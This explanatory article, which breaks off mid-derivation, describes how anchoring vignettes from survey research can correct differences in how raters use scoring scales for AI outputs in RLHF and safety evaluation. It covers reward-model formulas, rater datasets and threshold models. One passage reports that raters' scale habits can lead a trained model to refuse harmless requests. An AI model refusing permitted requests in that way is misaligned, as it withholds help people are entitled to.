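# Anchoring vignettes for making human ratings of AI outputs comparable across raters

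## Why can two people give the same AI answer different scores?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people will probably rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to train another model, the reward model, which predicts how people would score an answer. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. The people who judge the answers are called raters or annotators, and for the best-known models most of them are paid.

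Lambert writes that people are asked to judge answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one, though telling a good answer from a bad one is fairly easy. Recent models still depend on such judgements. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 to follow human preference and safety signals, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists "human and synthetic reward signals" as part of the model's training. Other AI models now supply some of the feedback too, but the developers do not publish how much.

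Most often, a rater compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, usually on a graded scale with options such as "much better", "slightly better" or "tie". Early work at Anthropic used eight grades with no tie, but trained the reward model only on which answer the rater preferred. Other projects ask raters to score each answer from 1 to 5 or give it a thumbs up or down. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that developers sometimes calibrate the data for differences between individual raters, but do not always document how.

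To get from choices to scores, reward models commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater chooses A, and a one-unit lead for A raises it to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Where raters have given numbers, developers can also train the reward model to reproduce them, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) with the 1-to-5 scores in the HelpSteer2 dataset. A rater's habits with numbers then directly affect the reward.

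Safety evaluation, in which people judge how dangerous a request or an output is, uses its own rating formats. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trained raters, who apply written guidelines and mark each item safe or unsafe, from crowd raters, who rely on their own perception to place each item in a harm category between "not harmful" and "completely harmful". Some projects use a slider from 0 to 100 instead. Unlike a yes or no, graded scores show how bad an item seemed, but they are harder to compare between people. Mishra and colleagues warn that raters' habits with the scale can affect the trained model, for example by making it refuse harmless requests.

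### One answer, two scores

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have failed their driving test for the third time and asks what to do. The chatbot offers half a sentence of sympathy, then explains how to rebook and suggests some exercises. Two raters score the answer for helpfulness from 0 to 100. Ines gives it 50 and Tom gives it 70.

They may agree about the answer's quality but turn that judgement into a number differently. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) describes raters who compress the 0–100 scale, stretch it or start from a different baseline. These habits can be summarised by an offset, which is the score a rater would give an answer of zero quality, and a slope, which is the number of points the score rises when quality rises by one. Suppose the driving-test answer has a quality of 60. Ines has an offset of −10 and a slope of 1, so she reports 50. Tom has an offset of 40 and a slope of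 one half, so he reports 70. For a poor answer of quality 20 they would report 10 and 50, and for a perfect one they would both report 90. Deducting 20 points from all of Tom's scores would not make them comparable with Ines's, because the gap changes with quality. But anyone who knew both raters' offsets and slopes could convert his scores into hers without either of them changing their opinion of the answers.

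The two raters may also have answered different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If Ines was looking for kindness and Tom for information, 50 and 70 may both be fair scores of different things, and rescaling won't make them comparable. Instead, the instructions can state which meaning counts or ask about information and kindness separately. Consistency checks won't catch this problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives repeatable scores. Finding it takes interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups respond.

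Ines and Tom may also read the question alike and use the numbers alike, but want different things from an AI. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged the same pair of answers. Raters took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A habit of scoring high or low cannot explain these disagreements, because they are about which answer is better. In samples the team checked by hand, the length of the answers played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the answers, which one rater may miss or take more seriously than another, played a part in 14% and 24%. In about a fifth of cases the user's request could be read in two ways, so the data mix differences in taste with differences in interpretation. When one user asked about acceptable ways to physically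 discipline a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other listed some ways. A rater who prefers the first answer has not made an error. The developer has to decide whose preference the model should follow, or build a model that adapts to its user, and both options require keeping the disagreement in the data.

One of the scores may also mean very little, perhaps because the rater was tired, stopped the slider in roughly the right place, or had no opinion but had to answer to complete the form. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Averaging repeated ratings reduces random error from raters who are making an effort. To deal with carelessness, researchers include items with a known correct response and drop the people who fail them. Correcting for how a careless rater uses the scale wouldn't help, because the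 corrected scores would still be arbitrary.

We can't tell from the 20-point gap which of these happened. Any one explanation could produce it, and several could combine or partly cancel out. Two raters who both say 60 may even disagree about an answer but use the scale in ways that hide it. Recruiting more raters for the same answer adds more scores with the same unknown mix of causes. Asking Ines to score the answer again next week would show how much her scores vary, and asking her what she took "helpful" to mean might reveal a different reading. Telling scale use apart from a real difference of opinion is harder, because it requires something that both raters are known to see in the same way.

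A developer who averages the two scores without asking why they differ gets 60, which is sensible if the gap was random. If the gap came from how the two raters use the scale, an answer that happened to go to raters like Tom will score higher than an equally good one that went to raters like Ines. If they interpreted the rating question differently, 60 measures a mix of information and sympathy that nobody asked them to rate. If they want different things from an answer, 60 represents neither rater's opinion.

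### Where people draw the line

Survey researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on health in India. The state of Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity, but also by far its highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, has one of the lowest. People in the United States report more illness than people in Kerala. Ranking the health of the three places by these reports would almost exactly reverse the true order.

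King and colleagues' simplest example is a survey that asks people whether they are a child, a young adult, middle-aged or elderly, but doesn't ask for their date of birth. In a country with low life expectancy, a respondent might call anyone over 40 elderly, while a respondent in a rich country might draw that line at 65. Two people aged 50 would then answer "elderly" and "middle-aged", although both know their age. A researcher who saw only these answers could easily conclude that the first country had the older population.

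The age in years is here the latent level: a person's or an item's real position on the quality in question, which the researcher does not observe. The age at which a respondent moves from one category to the next is a threshold. In symbols, a respondent who perceives a level Y* reports category k when

τ_(k−1) < Y* < τ_k

and every respondent has their own set of thresholds τ. When people at the same latent level answer the same question differently in a systematic way, researchers speak of differential item functioning, or DIF. The term comes from educational testing, where it describes a question that equally able students have unequal chances of getting right. It replaced "item bias", partly because that phrase had become politically charged.

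With AI outputs, the latent level is how helpful or harmful the output is, and a threshold is the point at which a given rater moves from one rating to the next, such as from "slightly harmful" to "harmful". A slider with a hundred positions would need about a hundred thresholds per person, so it is convenient to summarize them with an offset and a slope. This summary is rough, because Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that people's rating habits are often more complicated than that, and they mention raters who may use only the two ends of a scale.

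Harm also differs from age in a way that matters more. People generally know how old they are, but they may perceive the harm in a text quite differently, and no birth certificate exists to settle it. Mishra and colleagues therefore describe a rating in two stages. Rater j perceives the severity V_i of item i as

V_i^j = f_j(V_i)

where f_j is that rater's own way of perceiving severity. The rater then converts the perceived severity into a score, with some probability for each category. Values and readings of the criterion enter through f_j, and scale use enters in the conversion. The dataset records only the final score.

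### Two datasets that keep track of the rater

Studying why people score the same answer differently requires knowing which scores came from the same person, and many AI feedback datasets leave that out. PRISM and PluriHarms are two public datasets that include it.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, some of them deliberately controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it, and no guidelines described a good answer. Each score has a rater code and links to a detailed profile of the rater. Kirk and colleagues chose scores over rankings partly because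 scores record how strongly someone prefers an answer, but they concede that scores are less comparable between people. Since participants wrote their own messages, two of them seldom scored the same answer, so someone with a low average may be a strict rater or may have received poor answers.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 raters in the United States each score the same 150 possible user requests for harm, from 0 to 100. The raters had to imagine that the assistant would give a helpful and accurate response. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Raters used their own values and judgement to score everything in between. The team had excluded eight of the original 108 raters for failing attention checks.

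Everyone in PluriHarms scored the same prompts, so it clearly shows that raters differ, but it does not settle why. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues interpret these patterns as differences in how people perceive harm. That may be right, but a habit of pushing the slider further would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues also found that the language model GPT-4.1 predicted a person's scores better after seeing 100 of that person's other scores than after seeing the group's averages, with a typical error of about 20 points instead of 25. The model may have inferred the person's values from those scores, or just a habit such as rarely going above 60.

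King and colleagues proposed having every survey respondent score a short, fixed example, called an anchoring vignette, on the same scale as the thing the researcher wants to measure. If respondents perceive the example at the same level, differences in their scores for it show how each of them uses the scale, and the researcher can adjust their other scores accordingly.

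## How do anchoring vignettes put people's ratings on one scale?

King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes for qualities that researchers find easier to illustrate than to define. One of their examples was political efficacy, which is people's influence over their government. Surveys commonly measure it by asking how much say a person has in getting the government to deal with issues that interest them. The five answers are "no say at all", "little", "some", "a lot of say" and "unlimited say".

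The team wrote five vignettes about people who lack clean drinking water. Moses wants to change this, but he can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares, so he puts up with it in silence. Jane could vote for an opposition party that has promised to act, but she sees no point because the government is certain to win. Alison and her neighbours back an opposition candidate who has made the same promise and seems likely to unseat their representative. Respondents said how much say they had, then answered the same question about each character using the same five options.

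If one respondent says that Moses has no say and another says he has some, they probably have different thresholds. This inference requires that both understand his situation in the same way (vignette equivalence) and that each uses the five answers for Moses as they do for themselves (response consistency). *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), an FAQ on the method, summarizes the idea as (DIF + A) − DIF = A. A self-rating contains DIF and the person's actual level, A, so subtracting the DIF that the vignettes reveal leaves A.

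King and colleagues recommended asking respondents to rate themselves first, then presenting the vignettes in random order, with character names that suit the respondent's culture and sex. If the vignettes came in order of severity, some people would assign one to each answer option. Researchers still do much the same. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a 2026 study, presented four vignettes in random order and gave the characters common Swedish names. The advice to put the self-rating first has become less firm, however, and *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* argues that reading the vignettes beforehand can help respondents understand the question.

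### Positions instead of scores

The simplest correction ignores the answer categories and uses only the order in which a respondent placed themselves and the characters. Suppose Nora and Paul each rate themselves, Moses and Jane from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). Nora gives Moses 2, herself 4 and Jane 5. Paul gives Moses 1, Jane 2 and himself 3. Nora reports more say than Paul, but she places herself below Jane, while he places himself above Jane. If Jane's situation means the same to both, Paul has more say than Nora.

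With two vignettes, a self-rating can take one of five positions:

1. below Moses
2. level with Moses
3. between Moses and Jane
4. level with Jane
5. above Jane

Nora is at position 3 and Paul at position 5. In general, a respondent rates the J vignettes z_1 < z_2 < … < z_J and rates themselves y. The recoded value C is 1 if y < z_1, 2 if y = z_1, 3 if z_1 < y < z_2, and so on up to 2J + 1 if y > z_J. There are J positions level with a vignette and J + 1 below, between and above the vignettes, so three vignettes give seven positions and five give eleven.

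This recode needs no statistical model and no information about the respondent's background. It uses only the order of the answers, so the step from "little" to "some" doesn't have to equal the step from "some" to "a lot". But it doesn't measure distance. Two people above Jane may have very different amounts of influence, and someone "level with Jane" has chosen the same category for both, so their real level may be somewhat higher or lower than hers. A short answer scale also limits how many positions a person can use. Someone who spreads five vignettes across all five categories has to give themselves the same rating as one of the characters.

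King and colleagues tried asking people directly which character they resemble most, but this worked less well than separate ratings, partly because respondents had trouble keeping all the vignettes in mind. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* also reports experiments in which combining the self-rating and the vignettes in one direct comparison made the answers less consistent and less informative.

### Ties and vignettes in the wrong order

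The recode works neatly only if respondents put the vignettes in the order the researcher intended. Many do not. They may give two characters the same rating, or decide that Moses has more say than Jane. Wand, King and Lau, in *anchors*, a guide to software for analysing vignette data, list all 13 ways in which a respondent can order two vignettes and a self-rating. Five of them are the clean cases above. The other eight, with z_1 for the vignette that should be lower and z_2 for the one that should be higher, are:

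| What the respondent did | Order of the ratings | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|
| Tied the vignettes, self below both | y < z_1 = z_2 | 1 |
| Tied the vignettes, self level with both | y = z_1 = z_2 | 2 to 4 |
| Tied the vignettes, self above both | z_1 = z_2 < y | 5 |
| Swapped the vignettes, self below both | y < z_2 < z_1 | 1 |
| Swapped the vignettes, self level with the lower rating | y = z_2 < z_1 | 1 to 4 |
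| Swapped the vignettes, self in between | z_2 < y < z_1 | 1 to 5 |
| Swapped the vignettes, self level with the higher rating | z_2 < y = z_1 | 2 to 5 |
| Swapped the vignettes, self above both | z_2 < z_1 < y | 5 |

A tie or swap doesn't affect a person's position if their self-rating lies outside the two vignettes. Someone who thinks that Moses has slightly more say than Jane, but that they have far more than both, still belongs at position 5. If the self-rating falls between two swapped vignettes, it is both below the vignette meant to be lower and above the one meant to be higher. The person could then belong anywhere from position 1 to 5, so the rating gives no information about their position. With three vignettes, the number of possible orderings rises to 75, according to *Personality traits and academic performance*, which used vignettes to correct students' ratings of their own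 personality.

Researchers have to decide what to do with people whose position is a range. They can leave these people out, which distorts the results if they differ from the rest. They can divide each person equally among the possible positions, as King and colleagues did at first. King (2007), in *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*, called this "wrong, but simple". King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, replaced it with a method that estimates how probable each position in the range is, given characteristics such as the person's age and education. Researchers can also choose the position within each range that makes respondents look as alike as possible, which shows the worst case for how well the survey can distinguish between them.

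The choice matters when ranges are common. Wand and colleagues analysed a survey in which 3,500 people rated their own freedom to express political opinions and the freedom of the people in six vignettes. With only five answer options, everyone had to give at least two vignettes the same rating, but respondents also disagreed with the intended order. Only 773 people used more than one category and never contradicted that order. In one pair of vignettes, a woman publishes criticism of the government in newspapers and sees little risk of reprisal, while a man speaks his mind although he knows that criticism is frowned upon. The researchers had intended the woman to be freer, but 32% of respondents rated the man as freer, 24% rated the woman as freer, and 44% rated them the same. After the researchers reversed the order of this pair and one other, the number of people who never contradicted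 the order rose to 1,246.

Even with four of the six vignettes, 1,013 of the 3,500 respondents had a range. When Wand and colleagues compared East Asia with Oceania using all six, the four ways of treating ranges gave quite different results. With three vignettes, the four results were nearly the same because fewer people had ranges.

### From positions to distances

A slider from 0 to 100 records distances as well as order, so two vignettes are enough for a finer correction. King and colleagues describe a simplified version for such scores, modelled on a method that John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey published in 1977 for placing voters and election candidates on a common scale. It assumes that a person's scores follow a straight line and contain no random error:

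y = a + b × level

Here a is the offset and b the slope, and both may differ from person to person. The same person scores the two vignettes on the same line. Since the latent level has no natural unit, we can define the lower vignette as level 0 and the higher one as level 1. The scores for the vignettes are then

z_1 = a and z_2 = a + b

The lower vignette's score is therefore the person's offset, and the gap between the two scores is the slope. Putting both into the first equation and solving for the level gives

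level = (y − z_1) / (z_2 − z_1)

Suppose two raters score AI answers for helpfulness. Both score the same two fixed answers, which serve as vignettes, and then each scores a different new answer.

| | Lower vignette | Higher vignette | New answer | Corrected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 20 | 60 | 50 | (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75 |
| Rater B | 50 | 90 | 70 | (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.50 |

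Rater B's answer has a raw score 20 points higher than rater A's. After the correction, rater A's answer is better, because it lies three quarters of the way from the lower vignette to the higher one, while rater B's lies halfway. Rater A would have given rater B's answer 40 points. A reward model trained on the raw scores would learn the wrong order for these two answers.

Both of these raters leave 40 points between the vignettes, so they differ only in their offsets. Ines and Tom also differ in slope. They scored the same chatbot answer about a failed driving test 50 and 70. Suppose they had also scored two vignettes of quality 40 and 80. Ines, with an offset of −10 and a slope of 1, would have given them 30 and 70. Tom, with an offset of 40 and a slope of one half, would have given them 60 and 80. The driving-test answer's level is (50 − 30) / 40 = 0.5 from Ines's scores and (70 − 60)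 / 20 = 0.5 from Tom's. Their 20-point disagreement disappears, which is correct because both perceived the same quality.

Corrected levels can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. If rater A gave an excellent answer 80 points, its level would be 1.5. The unit is the distance between the two vignettes, so replacing a vignette changes the unit. Real scores also contain random error, and dividing by a small gap magnifies it. If a rater leaves 40 points between the vignettes, a four-point error in the new answer's score moves its level by 0.1. With a gap of eight points, the same error moves it by 0.5. If a rater gives both vignettes the same score, the level is undefined, and if the rater scores them in the wrong order, better answers receive lower levels.

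### A model of levels and thresholds

Most vignette studies use a statistical model that allows for random error and works with a few answer categories. Its usual name is the hierarchical ordered probit, or HOPIT. Ordered probit is a standard model for answers in ordered categories, which assumes that everyone has the same thresholds. The hierarchical version lets the thresholds differ between people. In the form that King and colleagues proposed, respondent i has an actual level μ_i, which depends on characteristics X_i such as age, education and country:

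μ_i = β × X_i

The coefficients β show how much the level rises or falls with each characteristic. The respondent perceives this level with some random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The thresholds τ_ik, which convert the perceived level into an answer, depend on characteristics too:

τ_i1 = γ_1 × V_i

τ_ik = τ_i(k−1) + exp(γ_k × V_i)

V_i may contain the same characteristics as X_i. The coefficients γ show how the thresholds vary with these characteristics, and people with higher thresholds give lower ratings to the same perceived level. The exponential function keeps each threshold above the previous one.

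A second set of equations describes the vignette ratings. Vignette j has a level θ_j, which respondents perceive with normally distributed random error of standard deviation σ. They convert the perceived level into a category using the same thresholds they use to rate themselves. These equations contain both of the method's assumptions. θ_j has no index for the respondent because the vignette has the same level for everyone, and the same γ appears in the equations for self-ratings and vignettes. A computer then searches for the values of β, γ, θ and σ that make the recorded answers most probable.

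Self-ratings alone would not be enough, because the probability of an answer depends only on the distance between a person's level and their thresholds. For example, people in two towns might answer a question with two options, "little say" and "some say". In the first town, the average level is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. In the second, the average level is 1 and the threshold is 1.5. People in the second town have more influence but also expect more by the same amount, so about 31% of people in each town will answer "some say".

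Suppose both towns also rate a character whose level is 1, and the perception errors again have a standard deviation of 1. In the first town 69% will answer "some say", because the character's level is half a unit above their threshold. Only 31% will in the second town, where it is half a unit below. The thresholds must therefore differ by one unit, and since the self-ratings were identical, the towns' own levels must too.

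Peracchi and Rossetti (2013) describe DIF as essentially a problem of identification, meaning the data cannot distinguish between several explanations that fit equally well. The exponential function in the threshold equations technically lets a computer find an answer without vignettes, but King and colleagues call this identification dubious because it depends on the equations having exactly the right mathematical form, which nobody has reason to assume. They also simulated a case like that of the two towns 1,000 times, raising both the average level and the thresholds of one country by one unit. Ordinary ordered probit found no difference between the countries, while the model with vignettes estimated a difference of almost exactly one unit. Because they generated the data from the model itself, the simulation confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about how people answer surveys.

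Some researchers try to avoid vignettes by making stronger assumptions about how people use the scale. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) examines what self-ratings can show if differences in scale use are unrelated to the characteristics under study. That may be plausible when a treatment is randomly assigned. It is much less plausible when comparing countries, where the worry is that scale use differs between them. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) tests a single question for DIF using only the answers and each respondent's group. The test cannot distinguish whether a group's answers are more spread out or respond less strongly to the latent level, and the paper recommends it only when researchers lack several questions on the same topic.

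### Asking only some people to score the vignettes

The recode and the two-vignette formula work only for people who have scored the vignettes. The threshold model also works for people who haven't, because it estimates how thresholds depend on characteristics such as age, sex, education and country, and can then predict the thresholds of anyone whose characteristics are known. King and colleagues suggest showing each of four vignettes to a different quarter of the respondents, so that everyone answers only one additional question. Researchers could also put the vignettes in a pilot survey with different respondents from the same population and leave them out of the main survey.

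This saving depends on the assumption that, once the right characteristics are taken into account, a person's rating of themselves is statistically unrelated to their ratings of the vignettes. If people of the same age, sex, education and country who rate Moses highly also tend to rate themselves highly, they probably share a rating habit that the characteristics don't capture. King and colleagues recommend checking for this pattern and adding characteristics if it appears. The check requires some respondents who have rated both themselves and the vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises researchers who lack suitable characteristics to give the vignettes to everyone.

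For AI raters this may be a serious limitation. Ines and Tom could be the same age, live in the same city and have the same degree. A model that used only these facts would assign them the same thresholds and leave the gap between their scores unchanged. It could correct for differences between groups of raters, but not for the habits of individual raters.

*An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* (Huang, Wang and Zheng, 2021) presents a variant of the model that can capture some personal habits by including a personal term in the first threshold. Since each later threshold builds on the one before, this term moves all of a person's thresholds up or down together. It can represent someone who is strict or lenient throughout, but not someone who avoids the ends of the scale. The variant also requires several vignettes per person, so researchers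 can't give vignettes and self-ratings to separate samples.

The model can also estimate a single person's level. For someone who has not rated themselves, it can only predict the average for people with the same characteristics. If the person has rated themselves, the model combines that rating with the average. It gives the person's own answer more weight when people with the same characteristics differ more from one another. King and colleagues can estimate how much these people differ only if the survey has at least two self-rating questions about the same quality. One set of vignettes is still enough to correct several questions.

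### The China–Mexico study

King and colleagues tested the clean-water vignettes on 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 people in three provinces of Mexico. The surveys were pilots for the World Health Organization and finished in June 2002. The team chose provinces that were roughly representative of each country, but the results apply only to the people surveyed. Mexicans had recently voted out the party that had long governed the country, in an election that international observers widely considered free and fair. China had limited forms of local democracy and nothing comparable at the national level. The researchers therefore expected people in Mexico to have more say in government than people in China.

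But in the raw self-ratings, respondents in China reported more say than respondents in Mexico. Recoding the answers with five vignettes reversed the comparison and showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, who can't vote and has given up on being heard. This wasn't visible in their raw answers because many of them also rated Moses fairly high.

The threshold model led to the same conclusion. The team first fitted an ordinary ordered probit, which took account of age, sex and education but gave everyone the same thresholds. The coefficient for living in China was 0.670 (standard error 0.082). With vignettes and variable thresholds, it became −0.364 (standard error 0.090). Both coefficients are in standard deviations of the error in people's perception of their own influence. In pairs of respondents matched on age, sex and education, one from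 each country, the Chinese respondent would perceive more influence about 68% of the time by the uncorrected estimate and about 40% by the corrected one.

The change came from the thresholds, which were all lower in China than in Mexico. The one between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.059 units lower. The five characters fell around the two lowest thresholds for Mexican respondents and the two highest for Chinese respondents. People in China could therefore easily rate a character as having some or a lot of say when people in Mexico would rate the same character as having little. Other comparisons stayed the same. For example, more educated people reported more influence, and the coefficient for each year of education was 0.020 both before and after the correction.

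The model did not force the vignettes into any order, but their estimated levels followed the order the researchers intended, from 0.621 for Moses to 1.284 for Alison. This is some evidence that respondents understood them as points on one scale. However, the estimated error in perceiving the vignettes had a standard deviation of about 0.79, larger than the distance between Moses and Alison. By these estimates, more than a quarter of respondents would perceive Moses as having more say than Alison. The vignettes could still reveal a large average difference between two countries, because errors average out over hundreds of people, but they would be much less reliable for correcting one person's ratings.

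No independent measurement of political efficacy can confirm the reversal. The argument that the correction improved the comparison depends on what the researchers knew about the two political systems. That knowledge is persuasive evidence for the direction of the difference but cannot verify its size. People in China may also have understood the stories about opposition candidates differently, in which case the threshold model would have wrongly treated a difference in understanding as a difference in scale use. King and colleagues also compared self-rated eyesight with an eye test, which is a better check because the test is an independent measurement.

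Later work supports the finding about thresholds, though it isn't an exact replication. In *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, Zhou (2024) used new vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. The vignettes were about trust in government and the government's responsiveness, which is close to the question of how much say people have. Respondents in authoritarian countries tended to apply lower standards. A follow-up survey compared Beijing with Taipei, which have a similar culture and language but different political systems. From this comparison, Zhou concludes that fast economic growth is more likely than authoritarian rule to have caused the lower standards.

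The China–Mexico case was also extreme. In *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, Lin and Lee (2023) split the systematic variation in vignette ratings into a share due to the country and a share due to the vignettes. If everyone used the scale the same way, the country's share would be close to zero. In the China–Mexico data it was 0.903. In four other studies, about democracy, political interest and experts' judgements of political parties, it ranged from 0.011 to 0.069. In Lin and Lee's own survey, with about 2,000 people in each of nine European countries, it was 0.112. Respondents placed three invented parties on a left–right scale, and those in Hungary and Poland used the scale most differently from the others.

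The design of the vignettes may explain part of the contrast. The five characters in the China–Mexico study were close together, so they contributed little variation to the ratings, and the country's share of that variation was bound to look large. The three invented parties in the European survey ranged from clearly left-wing to clearly right-wing. Even so, corrections rarely seem to reverse the result, and in most of these studies the uncorrected ratings were already fairly comparable between countries.

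### When some people perceive a vignette less clearly

The original model assumes that everyone perceives every vignette with the same amount of random error. Wand and colleagues let the amount differ between vignettes, so their model gives less weight to those that people perceive less precisely. In the survey on freedom of expression, the standard deviation of this error ranged from 0.73 for a man who shares his real opinions only with family and close friends to 1.32 for a man too frightened to criticise the government even at home.

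Huang and colleagues go further and let the error differ between people as well. They suggest that respondents find it easier to judge a situation that resembles their own. An older person with poor eyesight can easily picture someone who needs a magnifying glass for small print, while a 20-year-old with perfect vision may know only that this person sees worse than they do. In their model, the standard deviation of the error is

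σ × exp(α × (μ_i − θ_j)²)

where μ_i is the respondent's own level, including influences that the survey did not record, and θ_j is the level of the vignette. If α is zero, this is the standard model. If α is positive, the error grows with the distance between the respondent and the character, and distant vignettes count for less in the correction.

They applied this to World Health Organization data on self-rated eyesight from China, Ghana, India, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, and estimated α at 0.031. At that value, the error is 3% larger than σ at a distance of one unit, 32% larger at three units and more than twice as large at five. This changed some of the results. In the following table, a positive coefficient means more difficulty seeing than in China, after adjusting for age, sex and education.

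| Country | Same thresholds for everyone | Standard vignette model | Error grows with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0.714 | 0.458 | 0.364 |
| India | 0.715 | 0.395 | 0.088 |
| South Africa | 0.361 | 0.212 | 0.071 |
| Russia | 0.249 | 0.092 | −0.074 |
| Mexico | 0.216 | 0.094 | −0.165 |

People in Mexico and Russia have slightly worse eyesight than people in China under the standard vignette model, but slightly better eyesight under the extended model. The estimates for age, sex and education hardly differ between the two models. Huang and colleagues found that the extended model fits the data better, but they admit that it might do so by accounting for some other problem, such as people using the scale differently for themselves and for the vignettes. They had no eye tests for comparison, so the better fit does not show which country estimates are right.

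Other evidence suggests that the standard model is too simple. In *Testing the specifications of parametric models using anchoring vignettes*, van Soest and Vonkova compared the rankings that the model implies with rankings taken directly from the order of people's answers. If the model is right, the two should agree apart from chance. The test rejected the standard model in all six areas of health, and an extended version did better. Such a rejection does not show which part of the model is wrong. In *Specification and testing of hierarchical ordered response models with anchoring vignettes*, Greene, Harris and colleagues changed the threshold equations so that researchers can test response consistency and vignette equivalence separately as well as together.

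## What has to be true for the correction to work?

Researchers who compare raw ratings assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Vignettes replace this assumption with two others, that each person uses the scale consistently and that everyone perceives the vignettes alike. *The heterogeneous thresholds ordered response model* (Peracchi and Rossetti, 2013) cites the economist Angus Deaton's point that researchers no longer have to assume that people rate themselves alike, but do have to assume that people are equally good at putting themselves in someone else's position.

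### Response consistency

A person satisfies response consistency if they move from one answer to the next at the same level, whether they are rating themselves or a character in a vignette. If τ_ik is the threshold at which person i moves from category k to the next, the assumption is

τ_ik (rating oneself) = τ_ik (rating a vignette), for every k

On a slider, it means the person's offset and slope are the same for both kinds of rating. People may still differ from one another. The same person may be strict about pain and lenient about sleep, as long as each question has its own vignettes.

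Someone claiming a disability benefit might break the assumption, because they have a reason to exaggerate their own back pain but not a stranger's. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) mentions such financial incentives, as well as social pressure on people who are not working. *Anchoring Vignettes* gives the example of the comedian Rodney Dangerfield, who was known for complaining that he got no respect and might rate himself below the character in any vignette. Wishful thinking could instead lead people to rate themselves too high.

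People also know far more about themselves than a vignette can tell them about a stranger. *Anchoring Vignettes* argues that this doesn't matter, because respondents will assume that the description contains everything they need. But Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* that it is hard to write a description as comprehensive as what people know about their own condition, so people may judge themselves by criteria that the vignette doesn't mention.

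### Vignette equivalence

Let θ_ij be the level at which person i perceives vignette j, leaving aside random error. Vignette equivalence is the assumption that

θ_ij = θ_j, for every person i

A vignette about a character who sees a doctor once a year could violate the equivalence assumption. People in a rich country may think of a preventive check-up and conclude that the character is in good health, while people in a poor country may assume that something is wrong. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues use this example to show how two groups can rate the same vignette differently because they picture people in different states of health. A researcher who assumed equivalence would mistakenly attribute the difference to the groups' thresholds.

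King and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a vignette describes concrete behaviour, which careful writing and pretesting can make fairly unambiguous, while an answer such as "some say" is inevitably vague. This is convincing for some topics. For example, in one survey, Irish students rated drinking habits from "mild" to "extreme", and the vignettes stated how many drinks each character had in a night. But Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues cite research in which cultural groups disagreed about the meaning of terms that sound concrete, including "household member", "cut" and "chest pain".

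### One quality with a shared meaning

Vignette equivalence holds only if the quality being rated exists and means the same thing to everyone. If some respondents take "say in government" to mean influence through elections and others take it to mean influence through personal connections, the two groups have no common scale on which to place the characters. King and colleagues therefore assume that people understand the question the same way and differ only in how they use the answer categories.

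If a quality has several dimensions, King and colleagues recommend a separate question and a separate set of vignettes for each. Their clean-water vignettes define only the electoral side of political efficacy. Measuring the influence people have through personal connections would require different characters.

### What a failure does to the corrected score

The two-vignette formula for sliders shows the damage most clearly. It places the lower vignette at level 0 and the higher one at level 1, and calculates the target item's level as (y − z_1) / (z_2 − z_1). Suppose a person with offset a and slope b perceives the target item correctly but perceives both vignettes d units too high. Their scores are

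y = a + b × level

z_1 = a + b × d

z_2 = a + b × (1 + d)

The gap between the vignettes is still b, so the formula gives

(a + b × level − a − b × d) / b = level − d

If a rater overestimates the vignettes by d but rates the target item accurately, the item's corrected score is too low by d. The two errors would have cancelled if the rater had overestimated the item by d as well.

Now suppose that the person perceives everything correctly but adds c points whenever they score a vignette. This violates response consistency. The vignette scores become a + c and a + b + c, and the formula gives

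(a + b × level − a − c) / b = level − c / b

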